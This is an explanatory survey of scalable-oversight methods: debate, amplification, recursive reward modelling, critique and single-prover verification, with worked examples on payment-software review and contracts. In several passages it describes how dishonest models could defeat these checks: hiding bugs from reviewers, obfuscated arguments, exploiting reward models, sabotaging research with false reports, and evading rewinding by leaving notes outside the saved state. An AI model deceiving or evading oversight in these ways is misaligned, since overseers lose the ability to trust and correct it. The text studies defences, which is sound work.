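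*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, addresses the judge's own errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. To handle these errors, it lets Bob choose a set of at most a fraction ε of the questions and, whenever one of these would go to a person, replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

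Letting Bob fill in answers, even wrong ones, protects against false claims. He could choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. If Alice's argument survives everything he could do, it survives that too, so her claim would hold with every human mistake corrected. The drawback is that true claims are harder to defend, because Alice can win only with an argument that withstands the worst answers Bob could fill in. The post states this result for debaters with unlimited compute and expresses uncertainty about how much of it carries over to realistic ones.

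Bob cannot write down his set, since that would mean giving a yes or no for every possible question. The post borrows a device from cross-examination instead:

1. The operator saves a copy of Bob at the start of the debate. The post calls this copy Cliff.
2. To find out whether a question is in Bob's set, the operator asks Cliff, and resets him after each answer.
3. The operator puts a random sample of questions to Cliff to confirm that he does not claim more than a fraction ε of them.
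4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may fill in the answer to any question that Cliff claims.

If ε is 1 per cent, Cliff should claim no more than about ten questions in a sample of 1,000. But Cliff must decide about each question without knowing how the debate went, so Bob has to think through a lot in advance.

The larger problem is that the fraction of wrong judgements depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1 per cent of the legal questions they normally meet, while trained debaters send them strange questions that fall mostly within that 1 per cent. The operator can observe which questions the debaters send, but then has to assume that people are rarely wrong on those, which is much harder to believe.

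A commenter on the post raised a related objection. If Bob picks his set after seeing the question under debate, he can include every question relevant to it. The 10,000 questions about one contract are a tiny fraction of all legal questions, so even a very small ε would let him overrule the lawyers on every clause. Honest Alice would lose every such debate. Defining ε as a fraction of the questions that could arise in this debate avoids the problem, but requires the stronger assumption about human accuracy on those questions.

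### What to measure before relying on a judge

The same discussion covered how to choose ε when the correct answers are unknown. One suggestion was to pay for better answers to a sample of questions, for example from teams of experts with much more time, and compare them with the ordinary judge's. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The second method finds the highest error rate the protocol can guard against while remaining useful. It gives no evidence that human judges err less often than that, so a designer needs the first method as well.

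The comparison should also show whether different judges make the same mistakes. If they do, adding judges will not help, and the designer has to improve the questions.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which debater benefits from a judge's mistakes. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling judges with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. On a test with equal numbers of sound and flawed clauses, a judge who accepts 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the flawed ones is right 80 per cent of the time. A judge who accepts 98 per cent of the sound ones and 38 per cent of the flawed ones is equally accurate, but nearly all of that judge's mistakes help a lying Alice.

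The test questions should resemble the hard cases. Judges can be scored on mathematics because the answers are known, but Buhl and colleagues warn that accuracy there may not carry over to subjects without known answers. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols seemed to succeed. They found that part of this success probably came from the human evaluators knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The designer should therefore test judges on subjects where the debaters know more than the judges do, and on questions taken from debates between trained models. Because debaters keep learning, the designer has to repeat the test during training.

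Random testing is an impractical way to show that a judge is accurate enough for long arguments. To have a 90 per cent chance of judging every step of a 10,000-step argument correctly, a judge can make only about one error in 95,000 steps. Confirming this error rate with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 284,000 test questions without a single mistake. A more practical test is to train a model to find questions on which ordinary judges and the slower expert teams disagree. If the model finds them easily, a dishonest debater probably will too.

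The debaters' predictions also need to be tested. The designer can test them, and any model that stands in for the judge, on the same random sample of undisputed lines that can reveal mistakes shared by both debaters.

Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block any type of question that these tests show people reliably get wrong. Alice would then have to defend her claim without such questions, and some true claims would have no admissible argument left.

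## How debate compares with amplification, recursive reward modelling and critique

Several other oversight methods also divide tasks too large for people into questions they can answer, but most don't make two models compete.

As a test case, suppose a model has made a large change to a company's payment software, and someone has to decide whether the change is safe to merge. That question splits into ten narrower ones, such as whether refunds still work and whether the change could expose card numbers. Each of these splits into ten more, and each of those into another ten. The questions form a tree of width q = 10 and depth d = 3, with 1,111 questions in all. A programmer can answer each of the 1,000 questions at the bottom in a few minutes.

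### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model, X, to imitate a person who has copies of X as assistants. One round goes as follows:

1. A person takes a question, such as whether refunds still work, and puts a helpful subquestion to a copy of X.
2. After seeing the reply, the person puts the next subquestion to another copy, up to a fixed number.
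3. The person combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that answer straight away, without the subquestions.

In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, a model X answers them, and the person weighs the replies and combines them into an answer that X is trained to give. At first X answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. Once X has learned those answers, the person can use it to help answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. If every round works, X eventually gives, in one step, roughly the answer that an enormous team of people would reach by working through the whole tree of subquestions.

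To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person asks subquestions and combines the answers. It then generates the data that X learns from.

The 2018 experiments used five toy problems, and a hand-written program took the person's place. In one problem, X had to find where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. To find where item 5 goes after 20 shuffles, the program asked where it goes after ten, then where an item in that position goes after ten more. Training on this problem took 7,000 calls to the program, and the other four took between 6,000 and 24,000. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. X learned almost as quickly as models that received those answers, but used about twice the computation per question. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that people can split up real tasks such as a code review.

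### Recursive reward modelling

In reward modelling, people rate what an agent produces, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed applying this repeatedly, so that agents trained on narrow tasks help people rate the work of agents with broader ones. For the payment software, this could work as follows:

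1. People rate answers to the bottom questions without help, and the first assistant trains on those ratings.
2. With its help, people rate reports on somewhat larger parts of the code, and a second assistant trains to write such reports.
3. A third assistant learns in the same way to report on a whole topic, such as security.
4. With ten of these reports in front of them, people rate the entire change, and the agent that writes the code trains on that rating.

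People decide which aspects of the agent's work the assistants evaluate, and they have to include everything that matters. If nobody assesses speed, the agent may write code that is safe but far too slow. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what is missing.

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. The agent can therefore find solutions that no reviewer would have thought of, but also outputs that the reward model overrates. In an Atari experiment they reproduce, an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned ever higher predicted rewards while its real score collapsed. They recommend collecting new human ratings throughout training, so that people can correct the reward model's errors as the agent finds them.

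### One-sided critique

The simplest of these methods adds a single critic. One model produces an answer, a second points out a flaw, and a person judges the answer without hearing a reply from the first. The person can reject the answer whenever the criticism is valid, which amounts to a very short debate, or treat the criticism as advice and rate the answer as a whole, which is one step of recursive reward modelling.

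Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on human-written criticisms of text summaries. People who could see the models' criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each one. They then ranked several machine-written reviews of each program. Because they already knew about one bug, they could easily tell whether a review had found it. A reward model learned from the rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to score well on it.

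Experienced programmers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review and still caught fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT, but CriticGPT reported more bugs that did not exist. Programmers who started from its review caught about as many real bugs as it did and reported fewer nonexistent ones. McAleese and colleagues tested only short pieces of code. They did not test changes across several files or bugs spread over many lines, which are common in large code changes.

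A person may also find the criticism hard to assess. One possible solution is to have another model criticise the criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests this and reports that judging a criticism is easier than producing one, and that the same can hold for a criticism of a criticism. If the second critic defends the original answer, the exchange becomes a debate.

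### What one review costs

Expanding the whole tree for the payment software takes q + q² + … + q^d = 1,110 answers to subquestions. If people did all the work, they would split 111 questions into subquestions and combine the answers, and they would answer the other 1,000 questions directly.

A recursive debate follows only one path down the tree. After three rounds, Alice has given qd = 30 answers, and a person judges one question at the bottom.

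| Method, for one code change | What the models produce | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, whole tree | 1,110 answers | Up to 1,111 |
| Amplification, top question only, with a trained X | 10 answers | 1, or none with an imitator |
| Recursive reward modelling, with trained assistants | 10 reports | 1, or none with a reward model |
| One-sided critique | 1 critique | 1 |
| Recursive debate | 30 answers and 3 choices | 1 |
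| Transcript protocol | 1,110 answers, all of which Bob checks | At most 1 |

The judgements in the last column vary in difficulty. In either form of debate, the person looks at one small step. With a single critic, the person may have to read several functions to check whether the complaint is justified. With assistants, the person has to weigh ten reports against each other.

The table also leaves out the work needed for training. Amplification never expands the whole tree during training, because each round adds only one level. Suppose each question splits into 10 and training uses 10,000 questions at each level. Three levels of splitting then take 10,000 × 10 × 3 = 300,000 answers, whereas expanding the full tree for 10,000 code changes would take about 11 million. Six levels take 600,000 answers, compared with about 11 billion for the full tree. Imitation therefore reduces the answers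 needed per question from roughly q^d to qd, the same as following one path in a debate.

This saving depends on X giving good answers to subquestions that nobody has expanded for it. The designer has to choose training questions that include the kinds of subquestion that come up at every level of the tree. After training, X answers in a single call without producing a tree, so a user who doubts the answer has no argument to inspect. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person, assisted by the model, also inspects the model from time to time during training.

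Bob may also need far more computation to make his three choices than the table lists if he has to search beneath every answer to find the false one.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might be an important limitation for amplification as well as debate. Amplification has no opponent who gains by hiding a flaw, but the problem can arise without one.

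Both debaters could prove that RSA-2048 is composite but could not factor it. If a person asks X whether the number is prime, and splits the question by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors, X learns to answer that a given small range contains no factor. This is true of practically every range it will meet in training. The person combines these answers, and X wrongly learns that the number is prime. X would get a training example that contradicts this only if it came across a factor. The person would get the right answer by asking X to carry out the steps of a primality test instead. So amplification depends on people choosing good ways to split a question, even in subjects they do not understand.

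Recursive reward modelling gives an agent an incentive to hide flaws. An agent that writes payment software gets a high rating if the assistants checking the code find nothing wrong, whether the code is sound or its bugs are too well hidden. The assistants are more likely to miss bugs if the agent is stronger than they are. Using copies of the same model for both roles narrows the gap in ability, but a copy may still be unable to find a bug that the agent itself does not know about.

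A lone critic faces the same difficulty as Bob when it can tell that something is wrong but not where. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognise flawed answers with how well they explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap narrows as models grow, which suggests that large models recognise flaws they do not explain. They identified misleading summaries less reliably by using the model's best criticism of each summary than by asking the model directly whether the summary was flawed. They add that their method may have favoured petty criticisms over serious ones.

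### How mistakes build up

In amplification, mistakes in lower answers carry into the answers built on them. Suppose 1 per cent of the bottom answers about the payment software are wrong, independently of each other, and each higher answer is right only if all ten answers directly below it are right. Then about 90 per cent of the answers are right one level up, 37 per cent two levels up, and almost none at the top.

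The limit on error is much lower for more robust questions. If a split has a sensitivity of ρ = 2, the error rate at most doubles at each level, so 1 per cent becomes no more than 8 per cent after three levels. If X also makes imitation errors that add one percentage point per level, the limit is 15 per cent. Stability therefore matters for amplification too, although researchers worked out the theory for debate. In the toy experiments, X was always somewhat less accurate than the person-and-copies team it was imitating, but its accuracy did not collapse as the problems became deeper.

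Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes grow or shrink when recursive reward modelling trains the next agent. They suggest using several assistants and training some to look for errors.

Debate has a different weakness. In a recursive debate or the transcript protocol, an honest Alice can lose because of a wrong answer about a minor point. In amplification, the same mistake does no harm if the person would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

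### What has a proof behind it

Irving and colleagues relate debate to games with polynomially many moves and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth, which are equivalent descriptions of PSPACE. Saunders and colleagues similarly place n steps of recursive reward modelling and n steps of debate at the same level of the polynomial hierarchy. A single critic corresponds to the second level, where the task is to decide whether there is an answer with no valid objection.

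These comparisons assume models with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, the methods are about equally powerful, so the comparisons give little help in choosing between them. Leike and colleagues also sketch an argument by induction that if the first agent behaves as intended, and each agent helps people train the next one correctly, then all of them behave as intended. The argument requires keeping errors from accumulating, and they do not prove that this is possible.

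The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues limit what the honest side in a debate has to compute. The original papers on amplification, recursive reward modelling and critique contain no comparable result. This is an advantage for debate, though it matters less if debaters in practice fall short of what the theorems assume.

### The case for leaving out the adversary

In its simplest form, amplification is easier to train than debate, because X only has to predict an answer and gets feedback on every step. In a debate, the models learn from the outcome of the whole exchange, against an opponent that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues add that copies of X, unlike the members of a human organisation, have no conflicting interests to manage. The copies don't have to cooperate well, because X can still learn from them if ten do slightly better together than one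 does alone.

A debater also has a position to defend, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that a liar can win a debate by being more convincing than an honest opponent. It proposes a mediation procedure in which the models try to settle their disagreement in a way the judge can verify. This makes sense when the models disagree because one has made a mistake. The paper acknowledges that the procedure and debate are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model.

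### The case for an opponent

Debate has an advantage over amplification when the hard part is knowing what to ask. In the holiday example of Irving and colleagues, Alice proposes a destination and Bob only has to name a better one, if there is one. With amplification, a person who can only compare two destinations at a time has to build up the answer in stages, which takes ten levels and 1,023 comparisons for 1,024 destinations.

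The same applies to code. A reviewer who has never heard of a kind of attack will not ask whether the payment software is vulnerable to it, and a model trained to imitate this reviewer will not learn to generate that question. In debate, Bob wins by raising the attack. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification could gain this advantage by training a model to choose the subquestions most likely to expose inconsistencies in X's answers. That would reintroduce an adversary and the difficulties of training one.

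Debate has some experimental support. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games, which did not include amplification, and found that debate did best when the gap in skill was the same. They also found that all four worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

### Choosing between them

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and process reward models for agents in commercial use. Process reward models rate each step of a model's reasoning, and the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where people or software can often check a step on its own. Such checks are rarely available for open-ended work by agents.

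Developers have found another use for the amplification loop. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, improved by learning to predict the moves it would choose after a long search. A language model could likewise learn to immediately give the answers it now reaches through long reasoning. Here extra computation replaces the person who splits the questions, so the loop makes the model more capable without adding human supervision.

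For the payment software, it makes sense to start with a critic. It takes one extra model call, and a programmer can often confirm a complaint by running a test. If the critic finds nothing, or the programmer can't tell whether a complaint is right, debate is worth the extra work, provided the debaters are about equally able. The choice between the transcript and sensitivity protocols then depends mainly on whether the models can feasibly write out the full argument.

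Amplification suits work that people already know how to split up, such as going through a standard checklist for thousands of routine changes, especially if the finished model has to answer quickly. It is a poor choice if one missed question could be disastrous. Recursive reward modelling is more useful when people can recognise good work but could not have planned it. A novel, for example, has no single correct answer for two debaters to argue over. Leike and colleagues describe assistants that summarise a fantasy novel's plot and assess its characters so that a person can rate the book without reading all of it.

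## Verifying with one model instead of two

Complexity theorists have long known how to check a huge computation with the help of one untrusted party. Their methods don't work for AI oversight as they stand, because they depend on rewriting the computation as algebra, which nobody can do for human judgement. If they did work, developers wouldn't need Bob, or have to worry that he might fail to object.

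The proof that IP = PSPACE starts by replacing logic with arithmetic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The resulting polynomial matches the program on zeros and ones, but the judge can also evaluate it at other numbers, such as x = 7. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. If Alice lies about the result, she has to defend a wrong polynomial, and the judge will almost certainly catch her by checking it at a random point. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem relies on similar encodings. It shows that Alice can write a proof in a form that the judge can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits.

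Suppose one step of the program asks a lawyer whether clause 7 is acceptable. The algebraic method needs values at points between clause 7 and clause 8, but the lawyer can only answer for the clauses themselves. In a debate, Bob names the clause in dispute, so the judge only has to ask a question that makes sense to a lawyer. Chen and colleagues quote UK AISI's alignment team as saying that a result on interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

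### Why one prover is not always enough

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method with a single untrusted prover can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues attribute this to computations whose output depends on every answer the oracle gives.

Suppose, for example, that a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are, and that lawyers would reject exactly one. If Alice says word for word what an honest Alice would say if they accepted every clause, her messages give the judge no hint that anything is wrong. The judge can find out only by asking a lawyer about the bad clause. If that clause is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, a judge who asks about k of them finds it with probability k/1,000, so catching Alice two times out of three takes at least 667 questions.

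More rounds of discussion with Alice do not help, because her replies are the same in both cases. Limiting her computing power does not help either, because this lie takes hardly any. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) note in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that the theorem likewise allows interaction and holds even if the method only has to resist liars with limited compute.

Debate gets around the theorem because honest Bob considers all 1,000 clauses himself and names the bad one.

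The argument requires that a single answer can change the result of the computation and that the answers reveal nothing about one another, so there might be exceptions where either condition fails. Chen and colleagues find two cases in which one prover is enough, and each lacks one of these conditions.

### Fixing the answers before the spot-check

In the first case, the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Its fractional block sensitivity is then at most 1/ε. For example, if 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion and the majority decides, up to 16 answers can be wrong without changing the result, so ε is about 0.16. If earlier answers affect which questions come later, each answer is judged against the question that was actually asked.

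The main protocol for this case works as follows:

1. Alice runs M and lists every query with its answer.
2. She computes a short fingerprint of the list and sends it to the judge.
3. She proves that she knows a list with this fingerprint on which M makes exactly these queries and outputs yes.
4. The judge picks 2/ε positions in the list at random. Alice reveals the entries there and shows that they match the fingerprint.
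5. The judge puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs from Alice's.

The fingerprint in step 2 is the root of a hash tree. Alice hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one short string, the root, is left. To reveal one entry out of 2²⁰, she supplies the 20 hashes that connect it to the root. If she didn't commit to the entries first, she could wait to see which positions the judge picks and give correct answers only there.

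Step 3 uses a protocol by Kilian in which Alice writes a PCP, commits to it with another hash tree and reveals the few places the judge wants to read. The PCP theorem is useful again here because the claim concerns only the list, and checking whether M outputs yes with the answers on the list requires no human judgement.

If the true answer is no, any list that makes M output yes must contain more than a fraction ε of wrong answers. The chance that 2/ε randomly chosen answers include no wrong ones is at most 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent. With ε at 5 per cent, the judge needs 40 human judgements to reach that bound, and 90 to bring the chance below 1 per cent. The number of judgements needed does not depend on the length of the list.

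As written, the protocol often rejects an honest Alice who predicts people's answers instead of asking them. If she is wrong about 1 per cent of the answers, all 40 that the judge checks will match only 67 per cent of the time. The judge could instead check 200 answers and accept up to five mismatches. Honest Alice would then pass about 98 per cent of the time, and a liar who needs 5 per cent of the answers to be wrong would pass about 6 per cent of the time.

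The guarantee is computational because it assumes that Alice cannot find two lists with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for good hash functions but have not proved it. An Alice with unlimited compute could find such a pair and change her answers after seeing the judge's picks. The theorems on doubly-efficient debate do not assume that any such search is infeasible.

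Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptography, but the judge has to do more work. The judge makes on the order of d/ε queries, where d is the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers. The judge's running time grows with ε × ℓ × D, where ℓ is the total number of queries M makes and D is the depth of the circuit. For a million queries and ε = 5 per cent, this is 50,000 × D, which may exceed the time needed to run M. A computation that tolerates 5 per cent wrong answers also tolerates 0.1 per cent, so the judge can set ε to 0.1 per cent instead. This cuts this part of the machine time by a factor of 50 but requires 50 times as many human judgements.

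### An oracle that is a polynomial

In the second case, M can be as fragile as it likes, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree. Its answers then constrain one another, and a single query is enough. Suppose the oracle squares numbers, O(z) = z², and M asks about 2 and then about 5:

1. Alice finds a polynomial G that lists the questions. Here G(z) = 3z − 1, so G(1) = 2 and G(2) = 5.
2. She finds a polynomial F that lists the answers, F(z) = O(G(z)) = (3z − 1)², so F(1) = 4 and F(2) = 25.
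3. She commits to both and proves that M outputs yes when it asks these questions and gets these answers.
4. The judge picks a random number, such as 10. Alice reveals G(10) = 29 and F(10) = 841 and proves that both values match her commitments.
5. The judge asks the oracle about 29 and checks that the answer is 841.

If Alice had claimed that the second answer was 24, her F would be a different polynomial of degree 2, which could agree with the right one at no more than two points. The real protocol uses a finite number system large enough to make the chance of a lucky match negligible. If M makes a million queries and the oracle has degree 100, the polynomials agree at no more than 10⁸ points, so the chance of hitting one among 2¹²⁸ possible choices is below 10⁻³⁰. The guarantee again covers only liars with limited compute, this time because it relies on a lattice problem being hard to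 solve.

But M never queried the oracle about 29. That makes the method unsuitable for human judgement, because the one question that reaches the oracle would generally be meaningless to a person. Chen and colleagues have in mind databases such as the web, which a standard construction can extend to a polynomial. Evaluating that polynomial at a random point generally means combining every entry in the database, so the judge needs someone trustworthy to do it. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

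### Rewinding the model

A developer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one, which nobody can do with a human witness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this rewinding in place of cryptographic commitments. Cross-examination in debate works on the same principle.

Alice works out every value in the computation, including the oracle's answers, and encodes the whole record with an error-correcting code. The encodings of any two different records differ in a large share of their symbols, so reading a few symbols is enough to detect an error. Alice sends only the symbols the judge wants to read. For each one, the operator restores her to the moment when she had just finished the record and asks for that symbol alone. Her reply cannot depend on what else the judge has read, which has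 the same effect as fixing the record in advance. With Alice's help, the judge then recovers about 1.8/ε randomly chosen queries from the record and puts them to the oracle.

For robust computations, the judge accepts a false claim at most one time in three, even if Alice has unlimited compute, and repeating the protocol lowers this rate. After processing M's description once, the judge has a running time that depends on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, but barely on the length of the computation. The computation needs to be robust only on the input in question, whereas Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input.

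Guan and colleagues give another reason to avoid cryptography. They cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would, if correct, refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain problems are. If AI systems start to overturn such conjectures, an oversight method that depends on one would be a poor choice. The cited results do not break hash functions, so for now this is only a reason for caution.

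As with cross-examination, the guarantee fails if Alice can leave herself notes, whether in a file, on a web page or with another agent. So the operator has to restore the whole environment along with the model. This is easy for a model that only produces text and much harder for one with internet access.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with the six-pixel digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The computation took a majority vote over random choices of pixels, with the number of votes ranging from 256 to about 67 million. At every size, the judge needed a median of 74 to 80 queries, with the chance of accepting a false result set at 2⁻⁴⁰. Beyond about seven million votes, checking was faster than running the computation directly, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. However, Alice needed about 60 times as long as the computation.

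So few queries are enough only if the votes were very one-sided. For 80 random checks to reduce the error to 2⁻⁴⁰, about 30 per cent of the answers behind a false result must be wrong. If a false result needed only 1 per cent of the answers to be wrong, the same reliability would take almost 2,800 checks.

### When the judge runs the opponent

Chiesa and colleagues point out that a judge can turn the debate into a protocol with one prover by carrying out honest Bob's instructions itself. The judge exchanges messages with Alice, works out Bob's replies, and gives the verdict that the debate would have produced. An honest Alice still wins because she wins against every Bob, and a lying Alice still loses because the soundness of the debate means that honest Bob beats every liar.

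This does not contradict the theorem of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which rules out only judges that do much less work than M. In the transcript protocol, Bob goes through the whole computation, so a judge who takes over his part must do the same. Taking over Bob's part requires less work in the debate of Li and colleagues, because Bob only calculates weights and draws subclaims at random. This approach does not work for prover-estimator debate, because the proof constructs Bob from Alice's strategy and no single Bob is known to beat every liar.

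Reducing the transcript protocol to one model does not change the operator's electricity bill, because the operator was already paying for Bob's computation. It can, however, require more human time. For a contract with 10,000 clauses, Bob makes 10,000 queries and, as a trained model, predicts the answers. A judge who takes over his part can use the same predictions, but then has to trust the model behind them to recognise a bad clause. Without that trust, lawyers have to answer all 10,000 questions. The saving in human judgements therefore depends on having a truthful opponent.

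Chiesa and colleagues use the collapse to prove that, in general, computations with an oracle have no zero-knowledge proofs, even if the judge has as much time as the computation takes, or more. For example, an employer may want to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's judgement of medical records that the employer should not see. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the employer that the answer is right and reveal nothing else.

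The argument uses a simplified drug search in which laboratory test results are random. Alice claims to know a molecule that passes every test. If no such molecule exists, a lying Alice can pick one at random and behave exactly as an honest Alice would if it had passed. The judge can tell the two cases apart only by having that molecule tested, which means submitting its structure to the laboratory. So a judge who reliably catches the liar must also learn the secret structure when Alice is honest.

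A second debater does not help keep the secret hidden. If Bob has the secret, he may pass it on to the judge. If he doesn't, the collapse combines him and the judge into a single verifier, who must learn the secret.

To get around this, Chiesa and colleagues propose that the oracle digitally sign its answers. Alice collects a signed answer to each of M's queries and proves, without revealing the answers, that she has all of them and that M outputs yes when given them. The judge never queries the oracle, and the method works however fragile the computation is. Whoever signs the answers sees all the questions and must sign only genuine answers. Chiesa and colleagues present this as an alternative to debate for oversight in general, but it loses the main benefit when the oracle is human judgement. Alice can predict what a lawyer would say, but she can't forge the lawyer's signature, so lawyers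 must answer every query M makes. Signing is better suited to databases and laboratory instruments.

### Choosing which assumption to accept

| Method | Questions the judge asks | What the guarantee relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript protocol | At most 1 | An honest Bob who can repeat the computation |
| Committed list | 2/ε | A robust computation and a secure hash function |
| Polynomial oracle | 1 | An oracle of low degree and a hard lattice problem |
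| Rewinding | About 1.8/ε | A robust computation and no memory outside the saved state |
| Signed answers | None, but Alice needs one for every query | An honest signer and secure cryptography |

Chen and colleagues' complaint that debate needs two equally able models matters little for doubly-efficient debate, but their worry about truthfulness still applies, because training may not produce an honest Bob. With one prover, people answer randomly chosen questions whether or not any model objects.

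This independence requires robustness, which may be hard to confirm. If only 49 of the 99 papers support a conclusion, one false answer creates a majority. A judge who assumes that ε is 0.16 and checks 13 papers will probably miss it. The operator can prevent this by having M output yes only if at least 66 papers support the conclusion. Without a true majority, Alice then needs at least 17 false answers to get a yes, and 13 random checks will find at least one of them more than 90% of the time. This stricter rule also rejects true conclusions with narrower support, as does the sensitivity test of Li and colleagues. It is not yet known which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough, and Chen and colleagues would like to see this studied experimentally.

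A developer who runs Alice on its own machines can often do without the cryptography and the rewinding. It can save her list to a file that she cannot edit, have software repeat every step of M that involves no judgement, and then send randomly chosen answers to people to check. This takes the same number of human judgements and one more run of M's ordinary steps, which is little machine time compared with the 60-fold overhead of producing the proof in the digit experiment. The more elaborate protocols make sense when whoever checks the result lacks the resources to repeat M, as a regulator or a customer might.

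All these methods also need a precise description of M, so that software can follow everything except the queries. If a model argues in ordinary English, most of its inferences are matters of judgement and become queries. An argument that depends on all of them is then as fragile as the 1,000-clause contract. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when the judge has no description of the computation.

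## Training debaters, and what experiments have found

The debate theorems show that an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, but not that a trained model will debate honestly. In self-play, a developer has a language model debate copies of itself and adjusts its weights so that moves that earned high rewards become more likely. This produces honesty only if the model tries honest arguments during training, the judge rewards them, and the model keeps making them as its opponent changes.

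### What a safety case needs from training

In their 2025 sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent by debate to make it honest. The case for using the agent then rests on four claims, and the theorems support only part of it:

| Claim | What the theorems supply | What the developer must still show |
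|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Proof that good play exists | That training found it |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | Conditions under which the best strategy is honest | That judges and arguments meet those conditions |
| The agent does not become much less honest in use | Nothing | That continued training keeps it honest |
| The setting tolerates some errors | For prover-estimator debate, a limit on the share of wrong answers | That no single wrong answer does great damage |

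*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments among the sketch's further assumptions. The protocols deal with obfuscated arguments by requiring a full transcript or a stable argument. The other two are questions about training, namely whether learning settles on the best strategies (convergence) and whether the model tries them at all (exploration).

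The fourth claim limits where a developer can use such an agent. If the agent answers 95 per cent of questions correctly and reports on 1,000 experiments, about 50 reports may be false. A company can accept this if other people repeat the important experiments, but not if one false report could lead it to release a dangerous model.

### Learning what the judge will accept

Mathematicians have long known "no-regret" learning rules for small zero-sum games. Over many rounds, a player who follows one does almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. If both players learn this way, their average play approaches an equilibrium. A debate has far too many possible arguments to list, so *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Xinyi Chen, Hazan and colleagues, 2024) gives efficient no-regret strategies for players who can use a routine that searches for good moves.

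This result concerns average play, whereas developers usually deploy the latest version of a model. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can keep cycling through the three moves even as each move's average share approaches a third. Similarly, the latest version of a debater could be at a point in a cycle where it argues dishonestly.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out a second gap. The earlier analysis fixes the payoffs and assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct, so the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides. In the new paper's model, the debaters start out knowing only a set of possible judges. In each round, they receive a new question, Alice proposes an answer, and they debate it. They then learn the verdict, but never whether the answer was right. The paper measures success by the total number of wrong answers Alice proposes.

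One of its examples shows how rewarding wins can fail. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question every round, and Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. One argument is decisive, so the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, the judge accepts Bob's answer. Neither debater knows the right answer or which argument is decisive. Alice keeps the same answer and argument until she loses, then tries another combination at random.

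Suppose that Bob always agrees with Alice. One time in four, she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. She then wins every round, so she never changes her choice and keeps giving the wrong answer. Bob loses every round, but a designer who rates debaters by their worst-case losses would rate his strategy no worse than any other, because in the worst case Alice always has an unbeatable argument.

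The paper's remedy is to judge Bob by his regret, which counts only losses he could have avoided. To have no regret in this example, Bob can contradict Alice every time. She then loses with every combination except the right answer and the decisive argument, and she finds that one after 1.5 losses on average. In general,

wrong answers ≤ Alice's losses + Bob's regret.

To prove the inequality, let T be the number of rounds and U the number in which Alice gives the right answer with an argument that Bob cannot beat. All her wrong answers fall in the other T − U rounds. One debater loses each round, so T is Alice's losses plus Bob's losses. Bob's regret is his losses minus U, so T − U is Alice's losses plus Bob's regret, and Alice gives at most that many wrong answers.

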